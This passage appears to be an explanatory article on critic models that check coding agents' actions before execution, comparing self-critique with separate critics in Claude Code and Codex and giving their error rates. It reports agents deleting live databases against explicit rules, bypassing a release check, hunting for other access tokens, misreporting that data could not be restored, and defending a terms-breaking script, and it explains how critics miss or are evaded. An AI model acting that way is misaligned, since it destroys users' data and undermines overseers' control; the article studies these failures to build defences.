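# Checking an AI agent's actions against rules before its code runs

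## What a check before execution is

A check before execution is a review of a step that an AI agent proposes, made before the computer carries it out. These checks are now common in coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, writing and running commands or code until it finishes a task. Each proposed step, such as a shell command, a script run or a web request, is called an action (developers also say "tool call"). The actor is the model that proposes an action, and the critic is the model that judges, before the action runs, whether it breaks a rule.

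Users used to do this tedious job themselves, approving commands one at a time, and many still do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of approval prompts and over time stop paying close attention. Models now do much of the reviewing. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in current versions of Claude Code, terminal sessions start by default in a mode where a second model reviews actions in the user's place.

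### The agent loop

The language model inside a coding agent only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for an action, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out any requested action, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model sends a final message, which can take hundreds of actions.

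Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes a short example session. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model requests the command that runs the tests, and three tests fail. It then requests two files, reads them, requests an edit to one and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the model reports that it has fixed the bug.

A command exists as text in the program before it runs on the machine, so a check can examine it first. In Claude Code, a developer can attach a function, called a hook, to do this. If the hook rejects an action, the program does not run it, and the model receives the rejection instead of the output. The model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed, so a rejection need not end the task.

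Checking before execution matters because some actions leave nothing to review afterwards. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents went further than the user intended. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster.

### The price-collecting example

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to collect prices from forty shop websites into a spreadsheet. The agent opens a few product pages to find where the price appears in each page's code, writes a script that visits all forty shops, and proposes to run it. Some of the shops forbid this kind of automated collection, called scraping, in their terms of service. The action submitted to the check may be only `python collect_prices.py`.

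### Whose rules

Three different parties can have rules that bear on that command: the user, the user's organisation and the shops.

The user's rules come from the conversation, and most are unstated. A request for prices clearly permits the agent to visit shops, but it does not clearly permit the agent to open customer accounts in the user's name or rent a proxy service when a shop blocks it. Anthropic tells its critic to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under that instruction, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" authorises nothing because it is only a question.

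An organisation's policy applies to everyone who works there. It might forbid sending customer data to outside services, or changing a live database without a second person's approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a company can write its own policy for the critic in Codex, and that policy takes precedence over the individual user's. A user can override a denial for one retry, but the critic may deny the action again if the company's policy doesn't let users authorise that kind of action.

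Rules set by outsiders are the hardest to obtain. The owner of a website sets conditions for its use, here called third-party terms, and breaking them may be a breach of contract. Many owners also publish a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated visitors may or may not fetch. Neither the user nor the employer wrote these rules, and neither can waive them, so the terms still apply if a user adds "ignore the terms" to the request.

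These prohibitions are common. For *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) collected the terms and robots.txt files of 1,895 of the world's most-visited websites and found that 1,626 (86%) explicitly prohibit scraping in at least one of the two. At that rate, about thirty-four of the forty shops would prohibit scraping. This estimate is rough because the sample includes many kinds of site besides shops and excludes those that allow scraping under conditions.

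### Where the critic sits

A developer who wants a model to judge the agent's actions can place the critic in the actor's own conversation, in a new call to the same model, or in a call to a different model.

In self-critique, the actor judges its own action in the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues distinguish two forms of it in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026). The actor either writes the action and the verdict in a single response, or writes the action first and answers a question about it in its next turn. Both are easy to build because they need only an extra instruction. Khullar and colleagues note that coding agents often review their own code changes, and that tool-using assistants decide whether their proposed actions are safe to execute.

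A critic in this position has the actor's whole working context: the user's request, the files and web pages the actor has read, and the actor's explanations of what it is doing. If the actor opened a shop's terms page ten steps earlier, the text is normally still there. In a long session it may be gone, because the program summarises older messages when space runs short, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the summary. The critic also reads anything hostile that the actor has read, including any prompt injection, which is text planted in a file or web page that an agent mistakes for instructions.

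A new call to the same model begins with an empty conversation. The critic receives its own instructions and whatever parts of the session the developer passes on. It has the same training as the actor, and therefore the same knowledge and gaps, but it has not just argued for the action. The developer can instead call a different model, which has different training and may be cheaper or stronger. Both arrangements count as a separate critic because the judging happens in a new call with its own instructions.

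The designer of a separate critic decides what information it receives, and Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen differently. Anthropic passes on the user's messages and the agent's actions, but removes the agent's prose and the results of its actions. OpenAI passes on the user's messages, the progress updates that the agent shows the user, relevant actions with their outputs, and the action awaiting approval. It withholds the agent's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's critic can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does.

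This difference could decide the outcome for the forty shops. Suppose the actor has fetched a terms page that forbids scraping and has written the script anyway. The text of that page is the result of an action, so Anthropic's design removes it before the critic begins, while OpenAI's design can include it. Anthropic accepts this kind of limitation to keep planted text away from the critic. Its example is an agent that acts on "job abc123" when the user never named such a job. The critic cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a query result or made it up.

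### What a good check would have to do

In the price-collecting example, the critic first has to notice that there is something to check, because the command names a script but no websites. To learn what the command does, the critic must read the script and perhaps a separate file that holds the forty addresses. Anthropic instructs its critic, roughly, to evaluate the code when an agent writes it to a file and then runs the file, and to treat a chain of joined commands as one action.

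Checking the script may also be too late. Imperial and colleagues counted a single automated fetch of a site's content as scraping, though not a fetch of its terms or its robots.txt. By that standard, the agent could break a shop's terms while looking at product pages to see how they are built, before it writes the script. Some actions never reach a critic at all. Codex runs its commands in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and networks they can reach, and OpenAI sends an action for review only when it needs to go beyond those limits. If a user has already given the agent network access, its network requests may not be reviewed.

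The critic then has to look up the relevant rules, which are on forty websites in up to eighty documents. When Imperial and colleagues gathered theirs, a script tried the usual addresses, such as /terms and /legal, but protection services blocked it on around 30% of the sites. The researchers opened those sites by hand in a browser, which an automatic check cannot do. A further 139 sites had no terms and 77 had no robots.txt, so a critic also has to tell a missing document from a failed download.

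A check has to read both a site's terms and its robots.txt, even though robots.txt is easier to read. At 1,024 of the sites, the terms prohibit scraping and robots.txt does not, so a check that read only robots.txt would pass 63% of the sites that prohibit scraping. Reading only the terms is much safer but would still pass 101 sites where only robots.txt prohibits it.

The critic then has to decide, but a single verdict on the whole script works badly. Blocking it stops the agent from collecting data from shops that don't object, while approving it lets the agent scrape the shops that do. It would be more useful for the critic to list the shops to leave out, so that the actor can rewrite the script, and to ask the user about doubtful cases, such as terms that permit only personal use or a page that would not load.

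A critic also needs a reason to check a website's terms. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how the critic in Codex weighs what the user meant, where the action would run, what the security policy allows and how much harm could follow. The critic is meant to stop harms such as leaked secrets, deleted data and untrusted code. Anthropic describes similar targets for its own critic. Neither description mentions the terms of outside websites, so an organisation that cares about them would do well to cover them in its policy.

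### Miss rate and false alarm rate

Two rates measure a critic's errors. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of violations that the critic lets through. The false alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of permitted actions that it blocks. The table shows invented counts for a critic that has judged 1,000 actions.

| | Critic blocks | Critic lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
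| Action breaks a rule | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Action is permitted | 19 | 931 | 950 |

The miss rate here is 10 out of 50, or 20%, and the false alarm rate is 19 out of 950, or 2%. Overall accuracy would hide this difference. This critic is right 971 times in 1,000, but a critic that approved every action would be right 950 times while missing every violation. A low false alarm rate can also mislead when violations are rare. Of the 59 actions this critic blocked, the rules permitted 19, or about one in three.

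Lowering one rate usually raises the other. A developer who sets the critic to block doubtful actions will get fewer misses but more interruptions. Both rates also depend on what counts as one action. Approving the price script is one miss if the whole script counts as a single action, but it could be thirty if each shop counts separately.

### Early self-critique

Researchers had models criticise their own writing before they had them check their own actions. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model judge its answer against a written principle and then revise it. In their example, the model recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, criticises this as an invasion of privacy, and then advises against it. The revised answers became training data, so there was no action to hold back. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used the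 same cycle on models that were already trained, with the same model drafting, commenting and rewriting for up to four rounds. Performance rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks but hardly changed in mathematics, where ChatGPT's comment on its own work was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) applied self-critique to agents. After a failed attempt, the agent wrote down what had gone wrong and used the note on its next try. Checking after the action does no harm in a simulated household. Auto-GPT, an early program for running GPT-4 as an independent agent, put the criticism just before the action. Its prompt, preserved in *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) in a copy from April of that year, required every response to contain a "criticism" field, followed by the command. *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's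 developer forum, reproduces a run in which the task was to write a short story about flowers. The criticism was a reminder to avoid plagiarism and clichés, and the command was a web search for the meanings of flowers. The post expresses doubt that Auto-GPT needed the field.

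## The view that an agent can review its own actions

Auto-GPT prompted its model for general self-criticism. In later forms of self-critique, the actor answers narrower questions about which rules apply to an action and whether the action complies with them. Anthropic and OpenAI have each built a version, Anthropic with a prompt and OpenAI through training.

### The case for self-critique

The main argument is that the actor already has the information a reviewer needs, including any terms page it has opened and the script it wrote. Self-critique also takes little extra compute, because it adds only a few sentences to a reply the model is already writing, while a separate critic needs a new model call that rereads part of the session. The actor can also run the check while it is still planning and leave the problem shops out of the script.

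A developer can also train a model to check itself, so that it does so without a prompt.

### The steps of a self-check

The actor first lists the rules that apply. For the price script, these come from the user, the company and each shop. It then checks whether it has the facts to apply them. If it has read the terms of only six shops, it has to fetch the other thirty-four. Next it compares the script with each rule, and may find that the script visits a shop whose terms forbid automated collection. Depending on what it finds, it runs the script, revises it to leave that shop out, or stops and asks the user.

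Any of these steps can fail. An actor that overlooks the shops' terms will approve the script, however carefully it does the rest. An actor can also reach the right verdict and run the script anyway, because in self-critique the verdict is just text in the conversation. Unless the developer adds another control, the harness carries out whatever action the model requests next.

### The "think" tool

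Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (March 2025) describes a simple way to give a model the chance to make such a check. The developer gives the model a tool called "think", which accepts text. When the model uses it, the harness adds the text to the log. The programmer Simon Willison, in a piece also titled *The "think" tool*, points out that the tool "does nothing at all". It is useful because the model writes out its reasoning after seeing the result of one action and before requesting the next.

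In its most successful test, Anthropic paired the tool with a prompt that closely matches the steps above. Anthropic used the prompt to instruct the model to list the rules that applied to the request, check that it had all the required information, verify that the planned action complied with every policy, and check the results of earlier actions for errors. In one of the prompt's worked examples, a customer wants to cancel a flight. The model lists the information it needs, which is the customer's ID, the reservation ID and the reason for cancelling. It then checks whether the customer booked within the last 24 hours and, if not, checks the ticket class and insurance. It also confirms that the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip.

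Anthropic measured the effect with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tau-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers, follows a written policy and changes records in a database. The table shows how often the model completed a task on a single attempt, and how often it would complete the same task on all five of five independent attempts. Extended thinking is a mode in which the model reasons at length before it starts its reply.

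| Configuration | Airline, one attempt | Airline, all five | Retail, one attempt | Retail, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 33.2% | 10.0% | 78.3% | 58.3% |
| Extended thinking | 41.2% | 16.0% | 77.0% | 54.8% |
| "Think" tool alone | 40.4% | 10.0% | 81.2% | 62.6% |
| "Think" tool with prompt | 58.4% | 34.0% | – | – |

On the airline policy, the harder of the two, the tool with its prompt raised success on one attempt by 25 percentage points. (Anthropic's own text gives slightly different figures, 37.0% and 57.0%, a gain of 20 points.) The tool alone helped much less: it raised success on single airline attempts, but over five attempts the model was no more reliable than without it.

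It is hard to tell how much of the large gain came from checking. The prompt's examples also explained parts of the airline's policy, such as how many free bags each class of member gets and which forms of payment a customer can combine. Anthropic did not test the same prompt without the tool, or with extended thinking, so the explanations may account for much of the gain. The test also scores completed tasks, and an agent can fail a task without breaking any rule.

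Anthropic recommended the tool for long chains of actions, for work governed by detailed policies, and for sequences in which a mistake has serious consequences. It found no benefit for single actions or for tasks with few constraints. In December 2025 Anthropic added a notice recommending extended thinking instead in most cases, because that feature had improved. Docker's documentation page *Think Tool* likewise calls such a tool unnecessary for models that can reason internally. The worked examples are also out of date. In notes on a 2026 session with the Claude Code team, Willison reports that adding examples to a system prompt is no longer best practice for Anthropic's newer models.

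### Training the habit in

Developers can prompt a model to consult a policy only if they supply the policy. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to train a model to know the policy and to consult it. Earlier methods, such as the constitutional training of Bai and colleagues, used written principles to produce or grade training examples, but did not teach the model the text of those principles.

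OpenAI started with a reasoning model that had been trained to be helpful but had received no safety training. It gave this model requests together with the relevant part of its safety policy, and collected the reasoning and answers. A second model, which also had the policy, filtered out poor examples. OpenAI then deleted the policy from the prompts and trained the first model on the remaining examples. Because the reasoning in these examples still cited the policy, the model had to learn to recall it. In a last stage of reinforcement learning, the second model scored new answers against the policy, and training strengthened the reasoning that led to high scores.

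In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple cipher to ask for a payment method that the police cannot trace, for use on a pornographic website. The user also tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, the model decodes the request, recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law, and identifies the attempt to trick it. It then refuses.

In December 2024 OpenAI reported that o1, a model trained this way, resisted such tricks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while also refusing fewer harmless requests. Those models are now old, and reasoning before answering is now standard. Some unsafe behaviour survives the training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes it to the base model, meaning the model before this training, and uses this finding to make answers safer.

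OpenAI's result shows that a model can learn to apply a written policy to its own output, but the tests covered answers to users, not commands run on a computer. The policy was also OpenAI's own and was fixed at the time of training. Each shop sets its own terms and can change them at any time, so an agent has to find and read them during the task, though training could still teach it to do this.

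### Whether models can correct their own mistakes

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), is the best-known evidence against self-critique. They studied what they call intrinsic self-correction, in which a model tries to correct its answer without outside help, such as a tool, a person or another model. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and then answered again.

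Accuracy fell for almost every model and test. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of review, and Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on a multiple-choice common-sense test. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it did change an answer, it was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

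Huang and colleagues also explain why earlier work looked more promising. Some studies, including that of Shinn and colleagues, had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This raised GPT-3.5's score on the mathematics problems from 75.9% to 84.3%, because the model never revised a right answer. Madaan and colleagues had reported a large gain on a constrained writing task, but their first prompt left out instructions that the review prompt contained. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. For a coding agent, this suggests stating the rule clearly at the start of the task instead of saving it for the review.

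Unlike the models in these experiments, an actor that opens a shop's terms before judging its script has consulted an outside source, so its check is no longer intrinsic. Huang and colleagues' result applies more directly to an actor that judges the script from memory or misreads the right text.

Later work mostly supports the finding but explains it differently, although *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) takes the opposite side, as its title indicates. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) asked whether models fail to correct an error because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. A model corrected a user who wrote that one plus one is three, but ended its turn without comment when the same statement appeared in its own reply.

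Tsui defines the blind spot as the share of this ability that disappears when the error is the model's own:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate after an error in the model's reply ÷ success rate after the same error in the user's message)

In a test of 14 models without special training in reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%, meaning the models were that much less likely to recover from an error in their own replies than from the same error in a user's message. A model with this blind spot that recovers from 80% of errors in users' messages would recover from 28.4% of the same errors in its own replies. The gap resembles self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate an action more favorably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

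Just adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced it by 76.0%. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Typical examples in ordinary training sets contain no words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models contain dozens. Models trained to reason have therefore been trained on many more examples of self-correction.

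Most of the errors in that experiment were planted, however. When Tsui showed models errors they had made and left uncorrected, but attributed those errors to the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Attributing a model's errors to someone else therefore recovers only a small part of what it misses in its own work.

Tests on agents are also discouraging. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave agents planning tasks in which a hidden program checked every action, and a single impermissible action ended the attempt. The best agent solved 40% of the solvable tasks. Neither a memory of past mistakes nor an added critic improved on the plain agent loop. Most failed attempts ended with an action whose preconditions did not hold, and the agents changed their surroundings far more often than they inspected them.

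### Agents that broke their instructions

Three incidents show what can go wrong outside the laboratory. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software businesses, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them.

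When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked and violated explicit instructions. It also told him that restoring the data would not work, but he restored it. Since the agent was wrong about that, its explanation of why it deleted the database also deserves little trust.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the second deletion to 24 April 2026. It happened at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Information Age, the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a password or key. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that held the company's live data and recent backups. The deletion took nine seconds.

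*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, describes the incident from the perspective of Railway, the company that hosted the data. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave it control over the whole account, and sent Railway a deletion request. Users could undo a deletion made on Railway's website for 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted the data immediately. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to that interface.

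Crane had written safety rules into the project's configuration. When asked afterwards to explain its actions, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot itself. One of the rules, as Gizmodo quotes it, was "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands". The agent deleted the volume with a web request rather than with Git, a program for managing versions of code, so an agent that compared its action with the rule's literal words might have found no violation.

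Both incidents show that having a rule in the conversation is not enough to make an agent follow it. Neither directly tests self-critique, since the reports do not describe a deliberate check before the deletion. The agent's later ability to list its violations is weak evidence that a check would have worked, because by then it had learned from Crane's question that something was wrong. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, models also did better when someone else told them that something was wrong.

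The third case involves terms of service. Brent Baccala's *A Letter to Fin* documents a session from early 2026 in which he asked Claude to organise a queue of tasks for AI agents. Claude wrote a script that started more copies of Claude Code from outside the program, and checked that it worked. Without being asked, Claude also warned that the copies might stop to request permission and leave the script hanging. It offered to look for settings that would let the script run unattended, and Baccala agreed to one that skips all permission prompts.

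Claude did not mention that the script probably broke Anthropic's own terms. Baccala realised this only weeks later and wrote to Fin, Anthropic's AI support agent, which cited the terms. When Baccala confronted Claude, it first defended the script, then proposed a replacement that would have cost twenty times more than necessary. After more prodding, it produced an economical script that complied with the terms.

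This is one user's account, and the rules for such scripts have since changed. *Claude's Agent SDK Terms Still Miss the Mark*, by quinlanjager, explains that from 15 June subscribers' scripted use of Claude Code draws on a separate monthly credit. The case is still useful because Claude did review its work. It looked for reasons the script might fail to run and found one, but it did not consider the terms, and nobody had asked it to. Once Baccala raised the issue, Claude was able to write a compliant script, so the main failure was in the first step of the check, listing the rules that apply.

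### What defenders reply

Defenders of self-critique can accept all of this and still want the check, because a check that takes little compute is worth having even if it removes only some errors. If an agent would break a rule in 50 of 1,000 actions and a self-check stops 15 of those, the user is better off as long as it does not block too many permitted actions. A mistaken objection also does less harm here than in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, where a needless correction turned a right answer into a wrong one. An actor that wrongly doubts a permitted script may only lose time by asking the user.

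Addy Osmani, Morgan Westlee Lunt and Qing Wang of Anthropic describe a similar benefit in code review. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, they write that Claude now reviews code continuously, "more like spellcheck while you write", and catches most routine mistakes. In their account, Claude reviews and fixes most changes before a person looks at them, so the automatic review does not have to catch everything. Faults in code are also often easier to confirm than a breach of a website's terms.

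Defenders also expect the check to improve as models do, and some evidence supports this. After two rounds of review, Llama-2's score in mathematics fell by more than 25 percentage points, while the stronger GPT-4-Turbo's fell by only 1.5. In Tsui's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%, well below the 64.5% average of the 14 open models. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that the choice of model made more difference than the prompt or the design of the agent. However, Crane described the model that deleted PocketOS's data as the best on the market.

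The argument that self-checks are worthwhile because they take little effort is strongest where errors are small and numerous. If a self-check removes ten of the thirty-four shops that forbid scraping, the script breaks ten fewer sets of terms. A self-check protects much less against a single irreversible command, where one missed error can destroy a company's database. It can also do harm if users trust it enough to switch off their other protections. After the two deletions, Replit and Railway both changed the systems around the agent. Replit began separating test databases from live ones automatically, and Railway made deletions reversible for two days.

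## The view that a separate critic should decide

Replit and Railway responded to their incidents by changing the systems around the agent, and a separate critic is another such change. The critic's verdict is binding, unlike a self-check's, because the harness does not run an action that the critic rejects. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all offer this kind of review in their coding agents. Jer Crane was using Cursor's agent when PocketOS lost its data.

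### The case for separation

Trębacz and colleagues point out that OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval limit as "just another obstacle to overcome". The critic only decides whether one proposed action should run, and is not responsible for finishing the task.

Anthropic's incident log contains several examples of this pressure. In one, a preliminary check stopped a command that would have released new software, and the agent ran the command again with an option that skips the check. In another, the agent met a login error and began searching the machine's settings for other access tokens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a third case, in which Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload of the report to an internal drive failed. In all three cases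 the agent was trying to do what the user had asked.

Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and tuned its critic to catch it, along with honest mistakes such as mistaking a shared resource for a private test copy. The critic can also stop an agent that is following planted instructions or pursuing its own goal, because blocking an action works whatever the agent's reason for taking it.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that running the critic as a separate call also makes the approval policy easier to evaluate, monitor and improve. A developer can run thousands of recorded actions through the critic, count its mistakes and rewrite its instructions without changing the actor.

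### Which actions auto mode reviews

In Claude Code's auto mode, a critic approves actions in the user's place. A review takes time, so Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers and sends only one to the critic. Claude Code immediately runs commands the user has already approved and actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control. The critic judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

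Advance approvals can let commands bypass the critic. A user tired of prompts may approve every command that begins with `python`, and then `python collect_prices.py` or any other Python script would run without review. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had done this. Claude Code suspends such broad approvals while auto mode is on but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run `npm test`. Anthropic warns that even a narrow approval can let through a destructive variant of a command, and offers a setting that sends almost every shell command to the critic.

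The price script would therefore normally reach the critic. It might still pass easily, because the default rules allow read-only web requests and don't cover a shop's terms.

### What the critic receives

Claude Code gives auto mode's critic the user's messages and the agent's actions but removes the agent's prose, so that the prose cannot lead the critic to a bad decision. Anthropic's examples are that an agent might write that the user implicitly approved something earlier, or that a target definitely belongs to the agent. Either statement could be wrong, and a critic that read it might accept it.

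Claude Code also hides the results of actions from the critic, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. Anthropic argues that the critic rarely needs these results. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. The critic never reads the file, but it can see that the user did not ask for passwords to go to that address.

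When Anthropic added the agent's prose and the results of actions to the record the critic reads, the critic did worse on a set of real overreaching actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less room to influence the verdict. When the critic saw only actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest violations but blocked things the user had plainly requested. The record includes the user's messages because the critic cannot judge permission without them.

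Handing part of a task to a subagent, which is another copy of the agent, requires extra care. The main agent's instructions appear in the subagent's conversation where the user's message would normally be, so a critic that read only that conversation would treat the whole task as authorised. Auto mode therefore also reviews the task when the main agent hands it over, while the critic can still compare it with what the user said. When the subagent finishes, the critic reviews all of its actions and attaches a warning to the results if anything looks wrong.

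Removing the results of actions deprives the critic of facts, and Anthropic has since restored a few of them under its own control. According to its September 2026 documentation, Anthropic now gives the critic the contents of CLAUDE.md, a file of users' standing instructions for a project. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the critic. Developers can also attach a note for the critic to the result of an action, for example to report that a shop's terms forbid scraping.

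When a fact is still missing, the rules now require the critic to be cautious. For example, a command might delete a whole folder but identify it only by a variable whose value came from an earlier command's output. The critic cannot determine what would be deleted, so it blocks the command. The agent can try again with the folder's actual name written out.

### Block rules, exceptions and the trust boundary

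The critic's instructions have a fixed part, which explains how to work out what an action does and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic inserts three lists into this part, written in ordinary prose, that users and companies can change: trusted places, block rules and exceptions. One sample rule in Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* is "Never send repository contents to third-party code-review APIs".

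The list of trusted places sets the trust boundary between a company's own systems and the outside world. By default, the list includes only the folder where the agent is working and the online copies of that project that the user had already configured when the session began. A company has to add its own servers, storage and code repositories, or the critic will treat sending data to them as a possible leak.

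In March 2026 the default list had more than twenty block rules. They covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review on shared systems. By September the list was much longer and included changing internet address records, approving the agent's own code changes, and disabling a test that guards a security feature. The exceptions are narrower and cover routine work that would otherwise match a block rule, such as installing software the project already lists as a requirement.

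*Configure auto mode* divides the block rules into hard and soft ones, which differ in what can override them.

| Kind of block rule | Example | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Sending code or secrets to an outside party | Nothing within auto mode |
| Soft | Force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of a code repository | A listed exception, or a user's message that describes the exact action |

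"Force-push this branch" would override the soft rule in the table, but "clean up the repo" would not.

An organisation's soft rules do not bind its developers. Developers cannot delete an entry that the organisation has set, but they can add their own exceptions, which override soft rules. If an organisation needs a limit that no developer can lift, it has to use a hard rule or a control outside the critic.

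### A fast filter and a slower review

A critic that reasons at length raises fewer false alarms but needs more computation for each action. Anthropic therefore runs a quick judgement first and a longer one only when needed. The fast filter reads the record and answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If not, the same model rereads the record, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. The two prompts differ only in their last instruction, so the second reading can reuse most of the computation from the first.

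Anthropic published the error rates of this design in March 2026, using three sets of actions:

| Test set | What it measures | Fast filter alone | Filter and slower review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower review makes the critic usable by reducing false alarms. In a session of 200 actions, a false alarm rate of 8.5% would mean 17 needless blocks, and a rate of 0.4% would mean about one. However, the review also leads to more misses. It examines only actions that the filter has stopped, so it can wrongly release some of them and can't catch any that the filter let through. On the synthetic leaks, it released about 39 attempts that the filter had stopped.

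The 17% is the most informative of these figures because it comes from actions that agents really attempted, but it is also the least certain. It represents about nine misses among 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 9% to 30%. The set is small because each entry required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice. It excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which a critic might also find harder to catch. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast filter, so the filter's 6.6% miss rate may be too low.

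The 1,000 leaks give a more precise estimate, but of an easier problem. Although many of them used disguised commands, sending passwords to an unknown address is wrong under almost any instructions. Judging whether an agent may delete a branch is harder because it depends on who owns the branch and what the user asked for.

### Seeing the danger but misjudging consent

Anthropic examined the misses and found that the critic had usually identified the danger, such as a force-push, a deletion or a change to shared systems, but had wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the critic treated this as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one.

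The critic made these mistakes even though it had already been instructed not to treat a vague request as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions further and found no change that did more good than harm. A critic that interpreted consent more strictly would presumably block more actions that users wanted, which is how the version without the user's messages failed.

These misses also show a limit of separation. Removing the actor's explanations stops the actor from arguing that the user consented, but the critic can make the same argument from the user's own words, as it did in these cases.

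One solution is for the critic to disregard user consent when judging the worst actions, an approach Anthropic has since adopted in its hard rules. Under the default hard rule, which covers data leaks, the critic should refuse a transfer even if the user has asked for it. A user who still wants the transfer has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. This removes one source of error, but the critic still has to recognise a leak.

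### What happens after a denial

When auto mode's critic blocks an action, it tells the agent to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. The task continues, so a false alarm usually means one extra attempt. Stopping the whole task at every objection would be almost as tiresome as constant prompts. If the critic blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

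This limit is meant to stop an agent that keeps pushing toward something the user would not want, but it is weaker when nobody is present. In March, Claude Code ended unattended sessions that reached the limit. According to the September documentation, Claude instead keeps working without running the blocked action, so an overeager agent can go on trying.

A denial may also give the actor little information. In most sessions, recent versions of Claude Code return only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", with no explanation. This makes it harder for the actor to find a permitted route, but it may also make it harder to find one that the critic wrongly allows. If the critic fails to produce a usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

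Codex returns the critic's reasons to the actor. OpenAI instructs the actor not to seek the same outcome through a workaround or indirect execution. The actor may continue only with a materially safer alternative. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex finds an acceptable way forward after more than half of denials.

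An explanation would help the actor a great deal with the price script. If it learned which of the forty shops had caused the objection, it could remove them and run the rest. With only a fixed message, it might drop the wrong shops or give up.

### Changes since March 2026

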